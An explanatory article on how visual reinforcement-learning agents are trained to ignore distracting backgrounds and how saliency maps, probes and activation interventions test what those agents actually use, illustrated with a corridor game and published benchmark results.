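To ignore a changing background, a network needs some signal that the background doesn't matter. Researchers can supply that signal by altering the training images in ways they know to be harmless, or try to derive it from the rewards and what happens next. Each approach fails in its own way, and most of these failures appear even in a small corridor game.

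The corridor has 20 positions. The agent can move left or right, and walking into an end wall leaves it where it is. It earns a reward of 1 for every step in the last position. Behind the corridor, a film of 50 frames plays in a loop, whatever the agent does. The agent can therefore see 20 × 50 = 1,000 different images, but its reward depends only on its position.

### Altering the training images

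The mildest common form of data augmentation is the random shift, which moves the whole image a few pixels in a random direction. *MaDi* (Grooten, Tomilin and colleagues, 2024) describes forms that change the image much more. Random overlay blends the image with a photograph from a large collection, and random convolution passes it through a filter with random weights, which changes its colours and textures.

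Many agents store their past steps and train on each one repeatedly. Augmentation changes how a stored step looks each time, but not its action, its reward or what followed. The critic can fit all these versions only by giving them the same estimate of future reward. In the corridor, it would learn that position 12 is worth the same whether a kitchen or a forest covers the picture.

An algorithm called SVEA stabilises this kind of training by combining clean and altered images in every batch that the critic trains on. If s is a clean image, δ(s) its altered copy and s′ the clean image that followed, the critic's loss is roughly

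[Q(s, a) − y]² + [Q(δ(s), a) − y]², with y = r + γ Q′(s′, a′).

Here Q is the critic's estimate and Q′ comes from a slowly updated copy of the critic. The alteration changes the input but not the target y. The actor, which chooses the actions, trains only on clean images. It can still benefit from the alterations if it shares its image-processing layers with the critic.

An alteration can also destroy information that the agent needs. Cherepanov and colleagues blame shifts and crops for the failure of four methods to learn KAGE-Bench's platform game. Their best evidence is that the same PPO agent never learned the game with random crops but succeeded in every training episode with random coloured patches, which leave everything in place. The failures of CURL, DrQ and SVEA are weaker evidence because these methods, unlike PPO, learn from stored play, which could also explain why they failed.

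Augmentation also tends to help most with changes that resemble it. The coloured patches raised success from 4% to 23% when the test added four lights to the scene, but only from 1% to 3% when it rotated every hue. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Relevant Representation Decoupling for Visual Reinforcement Learning Generalization*, call this dependence on the choice of augmentation "generalization bias". Their method, T2RD, randomly chooses between overlay and convolution, and they report that mixing the two generalises better.

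None of these alterations would stop agent B from using a cloud as its cue to jump. A photograph laid over the whole screen obscures the cloud and the pit's edge equally, so the agent has no new reason to use the edge instead. Only an alteration that moved the clouds independently of the avatar would make them an unreliable cue.

### Learning a mask from the reward

MaDi tries to hide the background rather than teach the network to tolerate it. A small network called the Masker gives each pixel a number between 0 and 1, and the agent receives the image multiplied by this mask. A pixel with a mask value of 0 turns black, and one with a value of 1 stays the same. The Masker has three convolutional layers and adds only 0.2% to the number of parameters. It trains on the critic's loss, so it learns from the reward alone, without labels for the relevant pixels.

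If the mask hides something important, the critic's estimates get worse and its loss rises, so training makes those pixels visible again. Grooten and colleagues explain the benefit of hiding the background through strong augmentation. Each time the agent trains on a stored step, a background pixel has a new value, but the correct estimate is the same. Once the mask has darkened that pixel, the critic receives the same input every time. Hiding a plain background that never changes has no such benefit, so the method depends on augmentation and has some of the same limits.

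Grooten and colleagues call a pixel in a given image a distraction if changing that pixel alone can never affect the optimal policy or its expected return. They conclude that an agent can safely do without such pixels. This is true of any single pixel, but not always of several together. If the edge of a pit is 20 pixels long, changing one pixel leaves 19 that show where the edge is. Each of the 20 therefore counts as a distraction, yet masking them all would hide the pit. The training procedure discourages this, because the critic's loss would rise if the whole edge disappeared.

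Masks are also unsuited to some distractors, because they can darken a pixel but can't undo a colour change on the agent's own body or a camera movement. And because the Masker processes each frame separately, it can't use movement to pick out the avatar among several identical shapes. Grooten and colleagues nevertheless tested MaDi on the Distracting Control Suite, which includes colour and camera changes, and on a real robot arm with distracting videos in view. They report results better than or competitive with the leading methods.

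### Why reconstruction keeps the background

Agents such as Dreamer learn a world model and train using experience it simulates. The model compresses each picture into a short code, predicts the next code from the current one and the action, and predicts the reward. To help ensure the codes contain useful information, Dreamer also trains a decoder to redraw each picture from its code.

The decoder's loss depends on how accurately it redraws the pixels, whether or not they matter. Suppose a ball occupies 16 pixels of an 84-by-84 image. It makes up 0.2% of the picture, so omitting it may increase the loss less than blurring the background slightly. If the code has limited room, the loss tends to be lower when most of that room goes to the background. Predicting the reward works against this, but the reward is a single number at each step, compared with thousands of pixels.

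Freed and colleagues identify a second cause, which is Dreamer's assumption that its current latent state contains everything from the past that could help reconstruct the current image. A film's previous frames help a lot with this, so the latent state has to track the film over time as well as describe the frame on the screen.

A larger model may have enough capacity to reconstruct distractors and still learn the task. Freed and colleagues trained a simulated robot arm to lift a cube and to turn a tap in front of scenes from real buildings. DreamerV3 scored 435 with the cube and 105 with the tap when it had 0.7 million learned parameters, and 607 and 851 when it had 10.5 million. Their own model, VIBES, which doesn't reconstruct pixels, scored 562 and 757 with 3.3 million parameters. These scores were not significantly different from the larger DreamerV3's, although DreamerV3 had about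 twice as many interactions with the environment. The backgrounds stood still within each episode and came from the same 88 scenes in training and testing, so this was an easier test than an unfamiliar video.

Some world models still reconstruct the image but split the latent code into a part for the task and a part for everything else, and give the policy only the task part. One such model, TIA, assumes that the two parts evolve independently. Freed and colleagues point out that this assumption fails when a distractor interacts with the task. The clouds in the pit game would also violate it, because they slide whenever the avatar moves.

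### Grouping pictures by what follows from them

A more principled way to decide what a code should contain is bisimulation, which groups states by their consequences. Two states s_i and s_j can belong to the same group if, for every action a and every group G,

R(s_i, a) = R(s_j, a) and P(G | s_i, a) = P(G | s_j, a).

In words, they must give the same reward and have the same probability of leading to each group.

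In the corridor, all 50 pictures of position 12 can form one group, because moving right from any of them gives no reward and leads to a picture of position 13. The next film frame differs, but all pictures of position 13 also form one group. This reduces the 1,000 pictures to 20 groups. No two of these groups can be merged, because an agent that keeps moving right reaches the reward after a different number of steps from each position.

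Exact groups are too strict for most real tasks, since a tiny difference in reward is enough to separate two states. *Learning Invariant Representations for Reinforcement Learning without Reconstruction* therefore starts from a distance between states,

d(s_i, s_j) = max over a of { (1 − c) |R(s_i, a) − R(s_j, a)| + c W(P(· | s_i, a), P(· | s_j, a)) },

where c is a weight between 0 and 1. W is the Wasserstein distance, the least work needed to turn one distribution of next states into the other if d itself measures how far apart the states are. The distance is zero when two states behave identically.

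The paper's method, Deep Bisimulation for Control (DBC), trains a network so that distances between codes match a version of this distance. It compares randomly paired steps from the agent's stored experience and minimises

( ‖z_i − z_j‖₁ − |r_i − r_j| − γ W₂ )²,

where z_i and z_j are the codes of the two pictures, r_i and r_j are the rewards, and W₂ is the distance between the predicted distributions of the next codes. This version uses the actions that the agent actually took instead of searching for the action with the largest difference.

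Suppose the agent in the corridor always moves right and γ is 0.9. Two pictures of position 12 have the same reward and lead to the same position, so the right distance between them is 0, whatever the film shows. Positions 19 and 20 differ in reward by 1 and both lead to position 20, so their distance is 1. Positions 18 and 19 have the same reward but lead to positions 19 and 20, so their distance is 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. For positions 17 and 18 it is 0.81. A difference in reward therefore also affects the distances between earlier positions, while differences between film frames have no effect.

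This works only if the agent has found a reward. Before it first reaches position 20, every reward is 0, so giving all 1,000 pictures the same code makes the loss 0. The agent then can't tell the positions apart, which makes the reward harder to find. *Towards Robust Bisimulation Metric Learning* (2021) points out that many real-world tasks have rewards that are mostly zero or largely constant.

The theoretical guarantee is also loose. If a model merges states within a distance ε of each other, the error in its estimate of the best possible return is at most 2ε / ((1 − γ)(1 − c)). When rewards are between 0 and 1 and γ and c are both 0.99, distances can't exceed 1 and returns can't exceed 100, but merging states only 0.001 apart still allows an error of up to 20. The actual error may be far smaller.

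Freed and colleagues criticise a shortcut in DBC. By definition, W should measure the distance between next states using d, the quantity the method is trying to learn. DBC instead uses the Euclidean distance between the codes, so the result may not correspond to a true bisimulation.

### When a sufficient code still contains the film

VIBES, the model from Freed and colleagues, avoids distances between states. It keeps most of Dreamer's design but replaces the reconstruction of pixels with an objective that has two terms. Training maximises the expected sum over time of

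log [ p(z_t | z_(t−1), a_(t−1)) / q(z_t | history) ] + log p(r_t | z_t, a_t).

The second term is high when the code z_t predicts the reward well. The first term compares two predictions of the current code. The model p is given only the previous code and action, while a second network q, the adversary, is given the whole history of earlier pictures and actions. If q predicts better than p, the previous code must have lost information that the earlier pictures contained. With a perfect adversary, the first term is at most 0 on average, and it reaches 0 when the previous code and action predict the current code as well as the full history does.

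The corridor shows how the two terms work together. Suppose the code records only whether the agent is in position 20. That is enough to predict the current reward, but not the next code. Positions 5 and 19 have the same code, but a move to the right reaches the goal only from position 19. The adversary predicts the next code better because it has the earlier picture, which shows the position. The model can remove this advantage by giving position 19 its own code, but then it needs a separate code for position 18 to predict when the agent will reach 19. This continues until all 20 positions have different codes.

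The objective doesn't prevent the code from also containing the film. With 1,000 codes, one for every picture, the model can still predict the reward. It can also predict the next film frame as well as the adversary can, because the film runs in a fixed order. Random frames wouldn't change this, since neither network could predict them. The objective is therefore just as high with 1,000 codes as with 20. The definition of bisimulation also allows this, because putting every picture in its own group satisfies it.

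Freed and colleagues acknowledge this. They rely on a bottleneck to discard distractors. The code is a list of 50 numbers with a fixed overall length, and the model adds a little random noise to it. This limits how much information can get through, so storing the film leaves less room for the position. Their theory doesn't cover this effect. They also show that the noise makes a perfectly sufficient code impossible in any task where the reward depends on what has happened, because noise can turn any code into any other, however rarely. Their proof that the best solution is a bisimulation therefore describes an ideal case. For the real model, they prove only that training reduces the amount of missing information as far as the networks allow.

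T2RD has a similar gap. It divides its representation into content and style, and Wang and colleagues note that the content may include irrelevant things, such as the agent's shadow. They try to remove these by training the network to predict the next content from the current content and the action. But the shadow's next position follows from the agent's movements, so the network can predict it too, and the training does not penalise keeping it.

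### Scores after training with distractors

Freed and colleagues tested VIBES on six tasks from the Distracting Control Suite, at its easy level but with backgrounds, colours and cameras all changing at once. Agents trained for 500,000 steps on four background videos, and the test used four others. The maximum score is 1,000.

| Method | Average of six tasks | Reacher-easy | Walker-walk | Who ran it |
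|---|---|---|---|---|
| VIBES | 701 | 930 | 574 | Freed and colleagues |
| VIBES without the adversary | 606 | 925 | 556 | Freed and colleagues |
| HRSSM | 599 | 598 | 611 | Freed and colleagues |
| CoRe | 586 | 340 | 744 | Earlier study |
| VIBES with reconstruction | 417 | 360 | 639 | Freed and colleagues |
| CURL | 391 | 253 | 678 | Earlier study |
| DreamerV3 | 277 | 332 | 547 | Freed and colleagues |
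| DBC | 68 | 89 | 29 | Freed and colleagues |

HRSSM adds a bisimulation loss to DreamerV3 and hides parts of the images during training. CURL learns to recognise two random crops of the same image as a pair. CoRe learns to match its prediction of the next image's encoding with the encoding of that image.

The comparison between VIBES and its reconstruction variant is the most informative, because both have the same architecture. Replacing the two-term objective with reconstruction lowered the score by 284 points on average, but the drop varied widely between tasks. On Cheetah-run, VIBES scored 489 and the reconstruction variant 469, and on Walker-walk the variant scored higher, though not significantly. Freed and colleagues leave open why reconstruction sometimes remains competitive.

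VIBES scores 102 points higher than HRSSM on average, but more than half of that lead comes from Reacher-easy, the only one of the six tasks where the difference between the two is statistically significant. On Walker-walk, CoRe and CURL both beat VIBES significantly.

DBC's score of 68 is hard to reconcile with the original claims for it. *Learning Invariant Representations for Reinforcement Learning without Reconstruction* reports that DBC outperformed earlier methods with natural video backgrounds, and that an agent trained with moving circles in the background could cope with such videos. DBC also did best in a driving simulator, where it covered an average of 179 metres, compared with 123 for plain SAC, although the driving results come from only three seeds.

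Differences between the tests may explain part of the discrepancy. The original control experiments changed only the background, while the newer ones also moved the camera and recoloured the body. The implementation could also have contributed. Freed and colleagues ran DBC themselves and used AI coding assistants to implement competing methods, though they say they read and verified the code. Carelessness by a rival seems unlikely, since Roberto Calandra is an author of both papers. Freed and colleagues also cite a 2021 study in which DBC did poorly with unfamiliar distractors. The score is good evidence that DBC struggles in this harder setting, but it doesn't show that the original results were wrong.

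Tomar and colleagues had already questioned comparisons of this kind in their 2021 paper, *Learning Representations for Pixel-based Control*. Their simple baseline trained a network to predict rewards and its own next internal state. It learned with distractors in the background, without augmentation, reconstruction, contrastive pairs or bisimulation distance. They argued that more elaborate methods often did no better or failed in this setting, and that a method's success depends heavily on features of the task, such as how often it gives rewards and how far ahead the agent must plan. Averaging results over a few tasks can hide these differences.

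The VIBES results support their argument. Without the adversary, VIBES mainly predicts rewards and its own next code, much like the baseline from 2021. It still averages 606, slightly above every competing method in the table. The adversary adds 95 points on average, a significant gain. Freed and colleagues expect the adversary to help least when the simulator is deterministic and the picture shows everything relevant, because its part of the objective is then constant. Both variants in the table keep the bottleneck, so the comparison doesn't show how much the bottleneck contributes.

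### A target that the agent cannot move

In Reacher-easy, a two-jointed arm has to touch a target that appears in a new place in each episode. The task is structurally simpler than the others, yet only VIBES and its variant without the adversary solved it. Freed and colleagues suggest that many methods concentrate on what the agent's actions affect. The actions move the arm but not the target, so a representation built around control may leave the target out. The reward depends on the distance between arm and target, so VIBES has to encode both.

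This explanation fits some methods better than others. DBC also uses the reward, so a focus on control can't be the main reason for its score of 89. Reconstruction may lose the target because the target covers few pixels. Still, the problem is real for methods that deliberately keep only what the agent can control.

The usual way to find the controllable part of a picture is an inverse model, which takes two pictures and predicts the action taken between them. The film in the corridor doesn't help with this prediction, because the change from frame 7 to frame 8 is the same whether the agent moved left or right, unless the agent chose its actions based on the film. The network can therefore ignore the film without predicting any worse. In Reacher, the movement of the arm is enough to work out the action, so the network can ignore the target too.

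An inverse model trained only on one-step transitions can also give distant positions the same code. If the corridor's positions are numbered from 1 to 20 and each is encoded as its remainder after division by three, moving right changes the code from 0 to 1, from 1 to 2 or from 2 to 0, and moving left does the opposite. A move into a wall leaves the code unchanged, but the action is still clear because the first position has code 1 and the last has code 2. The model can therefore identify every action with only three codes, even though positions 2 and 20 share one.

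This code fails when the pictures are three steps apart, because three moves to the right and three to the left give the same remainder. Multi-step inverse models use longer gaps like this to make the network distinguish more states. But the designer has to choose the gap, and *Learning Action-based Representations Using Invariance* (2024) warns that a fixed choice may miss information needed for control. Its method uses an action-based form of bisimulation to capture the effects of actions over time.

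In 2021, Efroni and colleagues gave the multi-step approach a theoretical guarantee in *Provable RL with Exogenous Distractors via Multistep Inverse Dynamics*. An exogenous distractor, such as a film, changes by its own rules regardless of the agent's actions. If the actions have nearly deterministic effects on the rest of the latent state, their algorithm can learn that part efficiently. The experience it needs grows polynomially with the number of controllable states and doesn't depend directly on the number of distractor states or possible pictures. In the corridor, it would depend on the 20 positions, but not directly on the 50 frames or the 1,000 pictures. However, the guarantee doesn't cover Reacher's target, because the agent can't control it.

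Using the reward to decide what to keep has a different drawback, because what suits one reward may not suit another. A network DBC trained for walking could also support standing and running, which depend on the same features of the body. The DBC paper says it wouldn't help with picking up objects, because a walking agent learns to ignore them. Freed and colleagues likewise say that VIBES must learn a new code when the reward changes.

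### Scores after clean training

An agent trained on clean images, with a single fixed background, has no background film to store. In the corridor, each of the 20 pictures is then its own group, so bisimulation has nothing to merge. But the training images also give the agent no information about backgrounds it has never seen. Augmentation can supply the missing variety, and VIGOR, a method from Park and colleagues, adapts augmentation to world models.

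VIGOR builds on TD-MPC2, an agent that plans by predicting several steps ahead without reconstructing pixels. An unfamiliar background shifts the agent's initial encoding away from those seen in training. The model then bases each further prediction on the previous, mistaken one, so the error can grow.

To counter this, VIGOR applies only a random shift to half of each batch and a shift followed by an overlay to the other half. The model starts from the codes of these images and predicts the following ones. At each step, the loss is

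‖ d(ẑ, a) − z_next ‖²,

where d is the model's prediction from the current code ẑ and the action a, and z_next is the code of the real next picture with only a shift. A photograph over the first picture should therefore make no difference to the predicted future. A second loss keeps the codes of the shifted and overlaid versions of the same picture close together. The split matters, because applying strong alterations to the whole batch gave only 48% of VIGOR's performance on the control tasks.

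Park and colleagues trained all agents on clean images and tested them with seven types of distraction on six control tasks and four manipulation tasks, such as opening a door and lifting an object. The table shows average returns for VIGOR and five of the eight methods compared with it. SRM and SVEA use augmentation but no world model.

| Method | Control tasks | Manipulation tasks |
|---|---|---|
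| VIGOR | 777.6 | 131.8 |
| SRM | 752.0 | 91.8 |
| SVEA | 726.2 | 82.8 |
| HRSSM | 663.1 | 45.1 |
| DreamerV3 | 635.3 | 64.3 |
| TD-MPC2 | 599.1 | 40.2 |

On the control tasks, VIGOR's lead over SRM is small, at 3.4%, but the confidence intervals don't overlap. On the manipulation tasks the lead is 44%, but leaving the top and bottom quarters of the results out of the average lowers VIGOR's score to 58.7 and SRM's to 50.5. The lead is then 16%, and the intervals overlap. Much of VIGOR's advantage in manipulation therefore comes from its best results.

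VIGOR's gain over TD-MPC2 is easier to interpret, because both use the same underlying agent. VIGOR scores 178 points higher on the control tasks and more than three times as high in manipulation. Park and colleagues also report that VIGOR remained robust with other kinds of augmentation, and that adding it to DreamerV3 improved that agent too.

These scores are not comparable with those in the VIBES table, because the tasks, distractions and training differ, so comparing methods within each table is more informative. HRSSM scored more than twice as much as DreamerV3 after training with distractors. After clean training, it scored only 4% more on the control tasks and scored lower on the manipulation tasks. This pattern would be expected if HRSSM's bisimulation loss helps mainly when the training images contain irrelevant details to discard.

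## What inspection of the network shows

VIBES and similar methods try to keep the background out of an agent's internal representation, but a good score doesn't show that they succeeded, because the representation may still include the background while the layers that choose actions ignore it. To find out, researchers map which parts of the image affect the trained network's output, test what they can infer about the game from its internal activity, or alter that activity and see whether the actions change.

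### Blurring the picture patch by patch

Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, made saliency maps, like those from the Sonic experiments, by blurring parts of the picture. To measure how much one point matters, they blended the image I with a blurred copy A,

I′ = (1 − M) × I + M × A,

where the mask M is strongest at that point and fades out around it. If the ball in Pong is there, the blur smears it and makes its position less certain. They then ran the network on both images and computed

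S = ½ ‖ℓ(I) − ℓ(I′)‖²,

where ℓ is the list of scores, one per action, that the network converts into probabilities. Repeating this for every fifth pixel in each direction produces the map.

The probabilities depend only on the differences between the scores. If a blur raises three scores from 2, 1 and 0 to 3, 2 and 1, S is 1.5 but the probabilities stay the same. A patch can therefore show up on the map even if blurring it doesn't affect what the agent does. Greydanus and colleagues used the scores because these gave sharper maps than the probabilities did.

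The researchers checked the method on agents whose shortcut they had planted. A strip of pixels at the top of the screen showed which action an expert would probably take, and the agents learned to imitate the expert. For a control group of agents, the strip was random. Both groups played at or above the human baseline, and the researchers couldn't tell them apart by watching them play. The maps showed a clear difference between the groups in all three games. The maps also helped 31 students who compared two Breakout agents. The share who judged the control agent more robust rose from 35% to 58% after they saw the maps.

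A map is harder to interpret when nobody knows the answer in advance. One agent beat Pong's built-in opponent more than 95% of the time, often with a shot the opponent couldn't return. As the ball approached, the map highlighted the agent's own paddle and very little else, not even the ball. Greydanus and colleagues concluded that the agent was exploiting the game's determinism with a precise series of actions, much like agent A in the pit game. The map is weak support for this because the researchers blurred only the current frame, and the agent's memory could still have held the ball's course from earlier frames. Sticky actions or a delayed start would have tested the conclusion more directly.

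### Changing the game instead of the pixels

In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) found 46 claims based on saliency maps, drawn from 11 papers. Forty of the claims explained an agent's behaviour, but only three came with further experimental evidence.

They also objected to the blur because it produces images that the game could never show. To test three explanations that the maps seemed to support, they changed the latent state in a rebuilt version of the Atari games and had the game render the new image.

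The best-known explanation based on a saliency map comes from Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to break a wall of bricks. Strong agents often open a tunnel at one side of the wall, and the map lights up there, which suggests that they have learned to aim at tunnels. If so, the bright area should follow the tunnel when the whole wall shifts sideways. Atrey and colleagues found that it instead faded when the wall moved left and grew stronger when the wall moved right. Moving the ball and paddle to the left as well didn't restore the pattern. The brightness depended on where the tunnel was, so the map is not evidence that the agent has a general concept of tunnels. They measured only the maps, not where the agent then sent the ball.

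In Amidar, the saliency map often highlighted the displayed score as strongly as the player's character. Because the game is deterministic, the agent might have been using the score to look up its next move. The researchers froze the score, made it count down from 3,000, reset it repeatedly or replaced it with random numbers. These changes reduced the agent's reward by differing amounts, usually because it died early, yet the score stayed about as salient as before. Changes in reward and saliency had a correlation of at most 0.27. The map correctly showed that the agent depended on the score, but it gave almost no indication of how much a particular change would reduce the reward.

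The remaining explanation was that the Amidar agent had learned to watch for nearby enemies, because enemies seemed to light up on the saliency maps as they approached. Over 1,000 frames, the correlation between an enemy's distance and its saliency was never stronger than 0.3 in either direction. When the researchers moved the enemies, the correlation was close to zero for all five. The apparent pattern was hardly there, although the agent may still have avoided enemies in some way that the maps don't show.

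These results come from one kind of agent in two games, so they don't show how often such explanations fail. But they support Atrey and colleagues' conclusion that a saliency map can suggest an explanation but can't confirm it.

### Reading positions from the network's activity

A linear probe tests whether a network has extracted a particular fact from an image, such as the position of the ball. A saliency map highlights areas of the image but doesn't show what the network has extracted from them. To train a probe, the researcher freezes the network, records its internal activity g on many images, and trains a simple classifier to predict the fact from g. The classifier computes a weighted sum w_k · g for each possible answer k and picks the answer with the largest sum. If it does well on new images, the activity contains the fact in an easily accessible form.

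Anand, Racah and colleagues (2019), in *Unsupervised State Representation Learning in Atari*, used probes to compare ways of training image encoders. They used the games' source code to help find where 22 Atari games store facts such as object positions, giving them 308 labelled variables. The table gives F1 scores, which range from 0 to 1 and are high only if a classifier finds most cases of each value and is usually right when it predicts that value. ST-DIM, their own method, trains an encoder to match parts of one frame with the next frame.

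| Average F1 score | Always guess the commonest value | Untrained network | Trained to predict pixels | ST-DIM | Trained on the answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small objects, such as balls | 0.14 | 0.19 | 0.31 | 0.51 | 0.66 |
| Player's figure | 0.12 | 0.31 | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.81 |
| Other objects | 0.14 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| Score, clock and lives | 0.13 | 0.58 | 0.76 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
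| Average of 22 games | 0.14 | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.68 | 0.82 |

Even on a network with random weights, the probe scored 0.44, far above guessing. The image already contains the facts the probe tests for, and random filters preserve many of them. A successful probe is therefore evidence of learning only if it scores higher than the same probe on an untrained network.

The score and clock were the easiest facts to read, and small objects such as the ball were the hardest. In Boxing, one encoder reached 0.79 for the clock but at most 0.19 for either boxer's position. Anand and colleagues explain that it was trained to recognise which frames belonged together, and the clock was almost enough for that. Training can therefore easily favour an on-screen clock over the players, though none of these encoders learned from rewards, so the results don't show what a game-playing agent would extract.

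### Information that the policy may not use

Suppose that agents B and C from the pit game have the same internal code, which consists of two numbers. One is the distance x to the pit's edge, and the other is the position c of the cloud. Each agent jumps when the sum

u = w_x x + w_c c

passes a threshold. Agent C has w_c = 0, so it ignores the cloud, while agent B has w_x = 0, so it ignores the pit. A probe would find both facts in both agents and give identical results, because it sees only the code, not the weights that turn the code into actions. Changing c by 1 and keeping x the same changes u by w_c, which immediately tells the two agents apart.

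On the training level, a probe might not even show whether the code contains the position of the cloud, the pit's edge or both. The two move together there, so a classifier could predict either position from the other. To tell them apart, the experimenter would need images in which they move independently.

The VIBES paper has a real example of a code that is full of background. Freed and colleagues compared VIBES with DreamerV3 on the task of lifting a cube in front of scenes from real buildings. DreamerV3 learns partly by reconstructing its images. For each of six training runs, they encoded 50 episodes of 100 frames. For every frame, they found the five frames from other episodes with the closest codes, after scaling each number in the code by how much it normally varies.

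In DreamerV3, 40.9% of these neighbours had the same background scene as the original frame, compared with 8.0% in VIBES. There were 88 scenes, so the share would be about 1.1% if the code didn't depend on the background. The results for turning a tap were similar, at 41.0% and 5.6%.

DreamerV3's share may sound moderate, but it is close to the maximum. If each episode draws its scene at random, the chance that at least one of the other 49 episodes has the same scene is

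1 − (87/88)^49 ≈ 0.43.

The remaining 57% of frames have no neighbour with the same scene, so DreamerV3 seems to have grouped frames by scene almost whenever such a neighbour existed. VIBES kept much less of the background, though still more than expected by chance.

Even so, DreamerV3 did no worse than VIBES at the task with the cube. Its average score was higher, though not significantly (p = 0.25), and with only six runs per model the test could have missed a moderate difference. A policy can evidently succeed even when the code contains a great deal of background.

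DreamerV3's policy may still have depended on the background, because the same 88 scenes appeared in training and testing and it could have learned a suitable response to each one. To check, an experimenter could redraw a recorded episode with another of the 88 scenes, leaving the arm and cube where they were. If the policy assigns nearly the same probabilities to its actions at every step, it doesn't depend on which scene it sees; otherwise it does. Moving the cube instead would show how much the probabilities change when something relevant to the task changes. The new scene should be in place from the first frame because DreamerV3 has a memory. It should be a familiar one because an unfamiliar scene might also disrupt how the network encodes the cube.

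### Swapping and deleting internal signals

Redrawing the scene shows whether the policy depends on the background, but not where in the network that dependence lies. Activation patching can locate it. The experimenter runs the network on one input, replaces part of its internal activity with the activity from another input, and checks whether the output changes. For the robot arm, the two inputs would show the same arm and cube in front of different scenes. If z and z_other are their codes, the patched code is

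z_new = z + P(z_other − z),

where P keeps only the directions in which codes differ between scenes. If the action changes, and a random change of the same size has no such effect, the policy is using the information about the scene.

Editing the network's weights is another way to test whether an agent uses a signal. Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding RL Vision*, trained an agent without memory on CoinRun, with new levels generated throughout. They estimated how much each signal in a middle layer contributed to the network's prediction of success, then grouped the signals into features. One feature responded to coins, for example, and another to buzzsaws. To blind the agent to a feature with direction v, they changed the next layer's weights so that it received

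(I − v vᵀ / ‖v‖²) g

instead of g, where I is now the identity matrix. This removes the part of the activity that lies along v and leaves the rest alone.

After the researchers removed the buzzsaw feature, the share of levels the agent lost to buzzsaws rose from 0.37% to 12.76%, while losses to other hazards hardly changed, so the network had been using this feature to avoid buzzsaws. But when the researchers left the network intact and made the buzzsaws invisible, the agent lost 32.20% of levels to them. The agent must therefore have had other ways of detecting buzzsaws that the researchers had not found.

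The same agent once mistook a curved yellow-brown shape in the background for a coin. Its estimated chance of success rose from 95% to 98% for one step, but its behaviour didn't change. A distractor can affect a network's internal estimates without affecting its actions.

More recent work has applied interventions to planning. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. They trained probes on the network's internal signals to predict, for each square of the board, from which direction the agent would next step onto it, if at all, and which way it would next push a box off it. These probes did far better than probes trained on the board itself, so the network had computed information that wasn't easy to read from its input. By altering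 the signals, Bush and colleagues could steer the agent into forming and carrying out a different plan. The agent receives a symbolic grid instead of an image, so the experiment concerns planning rather than perception.

The chess program Leela Chess Zero gives a similar result. According to *Understanding Decision-Making Mechanisms in Neural Routing Solvers* (2026), Jenner and colleagues found in 2024 that its network encodes the best move several turns ahead, and that in some positions its output depends on this information.

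Interventions on language models have been less successful at changing actions. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), a classifier could predict from a model's activity how strongly the model favoured one action over others, with a rank correlation of 0.77, against 0.64 for a baseline based on length. But when the researchers pushed the activity in a direction associated with a particular action, the model switched to that action in only 3.6% of cases, the same rate as with a random push. They warn that this doesn't prove the information goes unused, because a different edit might have worked. Also, the classifier predicted how strongly the model favoured an action, while the push was meant to change which action it favoured.

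*Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) reports a related result for a language model that learned a board game through reinforcement learning. Training had reorganised how the model's middle layers represented whose turn it was, but shifting the activity along the direction that encoded the turn didn't by itself determine the move. Both language-model studies show that a clear internal signal isn't enough to explain an action. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (2026), an overview of the field, likewise treats probes and visualisations as sources of hypotheses and interventions as the way to test them.

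### Clearer features with more training levels

Hilton and colleagues found understandable features only because their agent had trained on many different levels. When they trained another agent on a fixed set of 100 levels, its features responded to irrelevant background objects. The agent's estimate of success also rose smoothly through each level, as if it had memorised how many steps remained. The network had no memory of earlier steps, so it must have used the scenery to estimate this, as agent B uses its cloud.

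This led to the diversity hypothesis, which says that understandable features tend to arise if, and only if, the training data is varied enough at the relevant level of detail. CoinRun's generator varies the layout of objects but uses only a few visual patterns and, as the hypothesis predicts, the clearest features were in the layer that located objects.

To test the hypothesis, they trained agents on seven different numbers of levels, with two agents for each number. Two researchers separately rated eight features of each agent. They counted a feature as interpretable if it consistently responded to the same kind of object and affected the agent's estimate of success in a sensible way. For each number of levels, the table shows the two agents' average result on new levels and the average of the four sets of ratings.

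| Training levels | New levels completed | Features rated interpretable | Lowest and highest rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 20% | 4–53% |
| 300 | 67% | 13% | 6–23% |
| 1,000 | 74% | 14% | 10–21% |
| 3,000 | 90% | 35% | 24–45% |
| 10,000 | 97% | 68% | 54–90% |
| 30,000 | 99% | 85% | 75–90% |
| 100,000 | 99% | 84% | 70–96% |

All the agents completed more than 99% of their training levels, so these differences did not show in their training scores. As the number of training levels rose from 100 to 1,000, the agents got better at new levels, but their features became no clearer. Beyond 1,000, both improved.

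The ratings have several weaknesses. The researchers didn't know how many levels each agent had trained on, but they could sometimes guess from how smoothly its estimates changed. They also stopped rating once the trend seemed clear, which could have exaggerated it. The criteria also penalised features that responded to the background, so an agent that relied on one particular cloud would get a low rating even though it would be easy to understand. Part of the trend may therefore arise because agents trained on more levels rely less on the scenery, rather than because their features are easier to understand.

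Another experiment by Hilton and colleagues suggests that the hypothesis needs refining. They tried to generate images that strongly activated particular features, but got only clouds of colour. They suspected that the game had too little visual variety, but retraining the agent with randomly generated artwork didn't help. They called the hypothesis "highly unproven" and left open whether it holds in other settings. Direct tests since then are hard to find, so the evidence still comes mainly from this one game.

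## Should agents learn to recognise objects first?

In the paper that introduced the video backgrounds, Zhang and colleagues also argued that researchers should first check that agents can learn to recognise and locate objects in tasks that involve little else. If the agents do well, researchers can then move on to harder dynamics and "be sure that the performance is caused by visual comprehension" instead of memorised trajectories.

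This recommendation is only about the order in which researchers use their tests. The claim that an agent should practise recognition before it learns to act would need separate evidence, from comparisons between agents that learned recognition first and agents that didn't.

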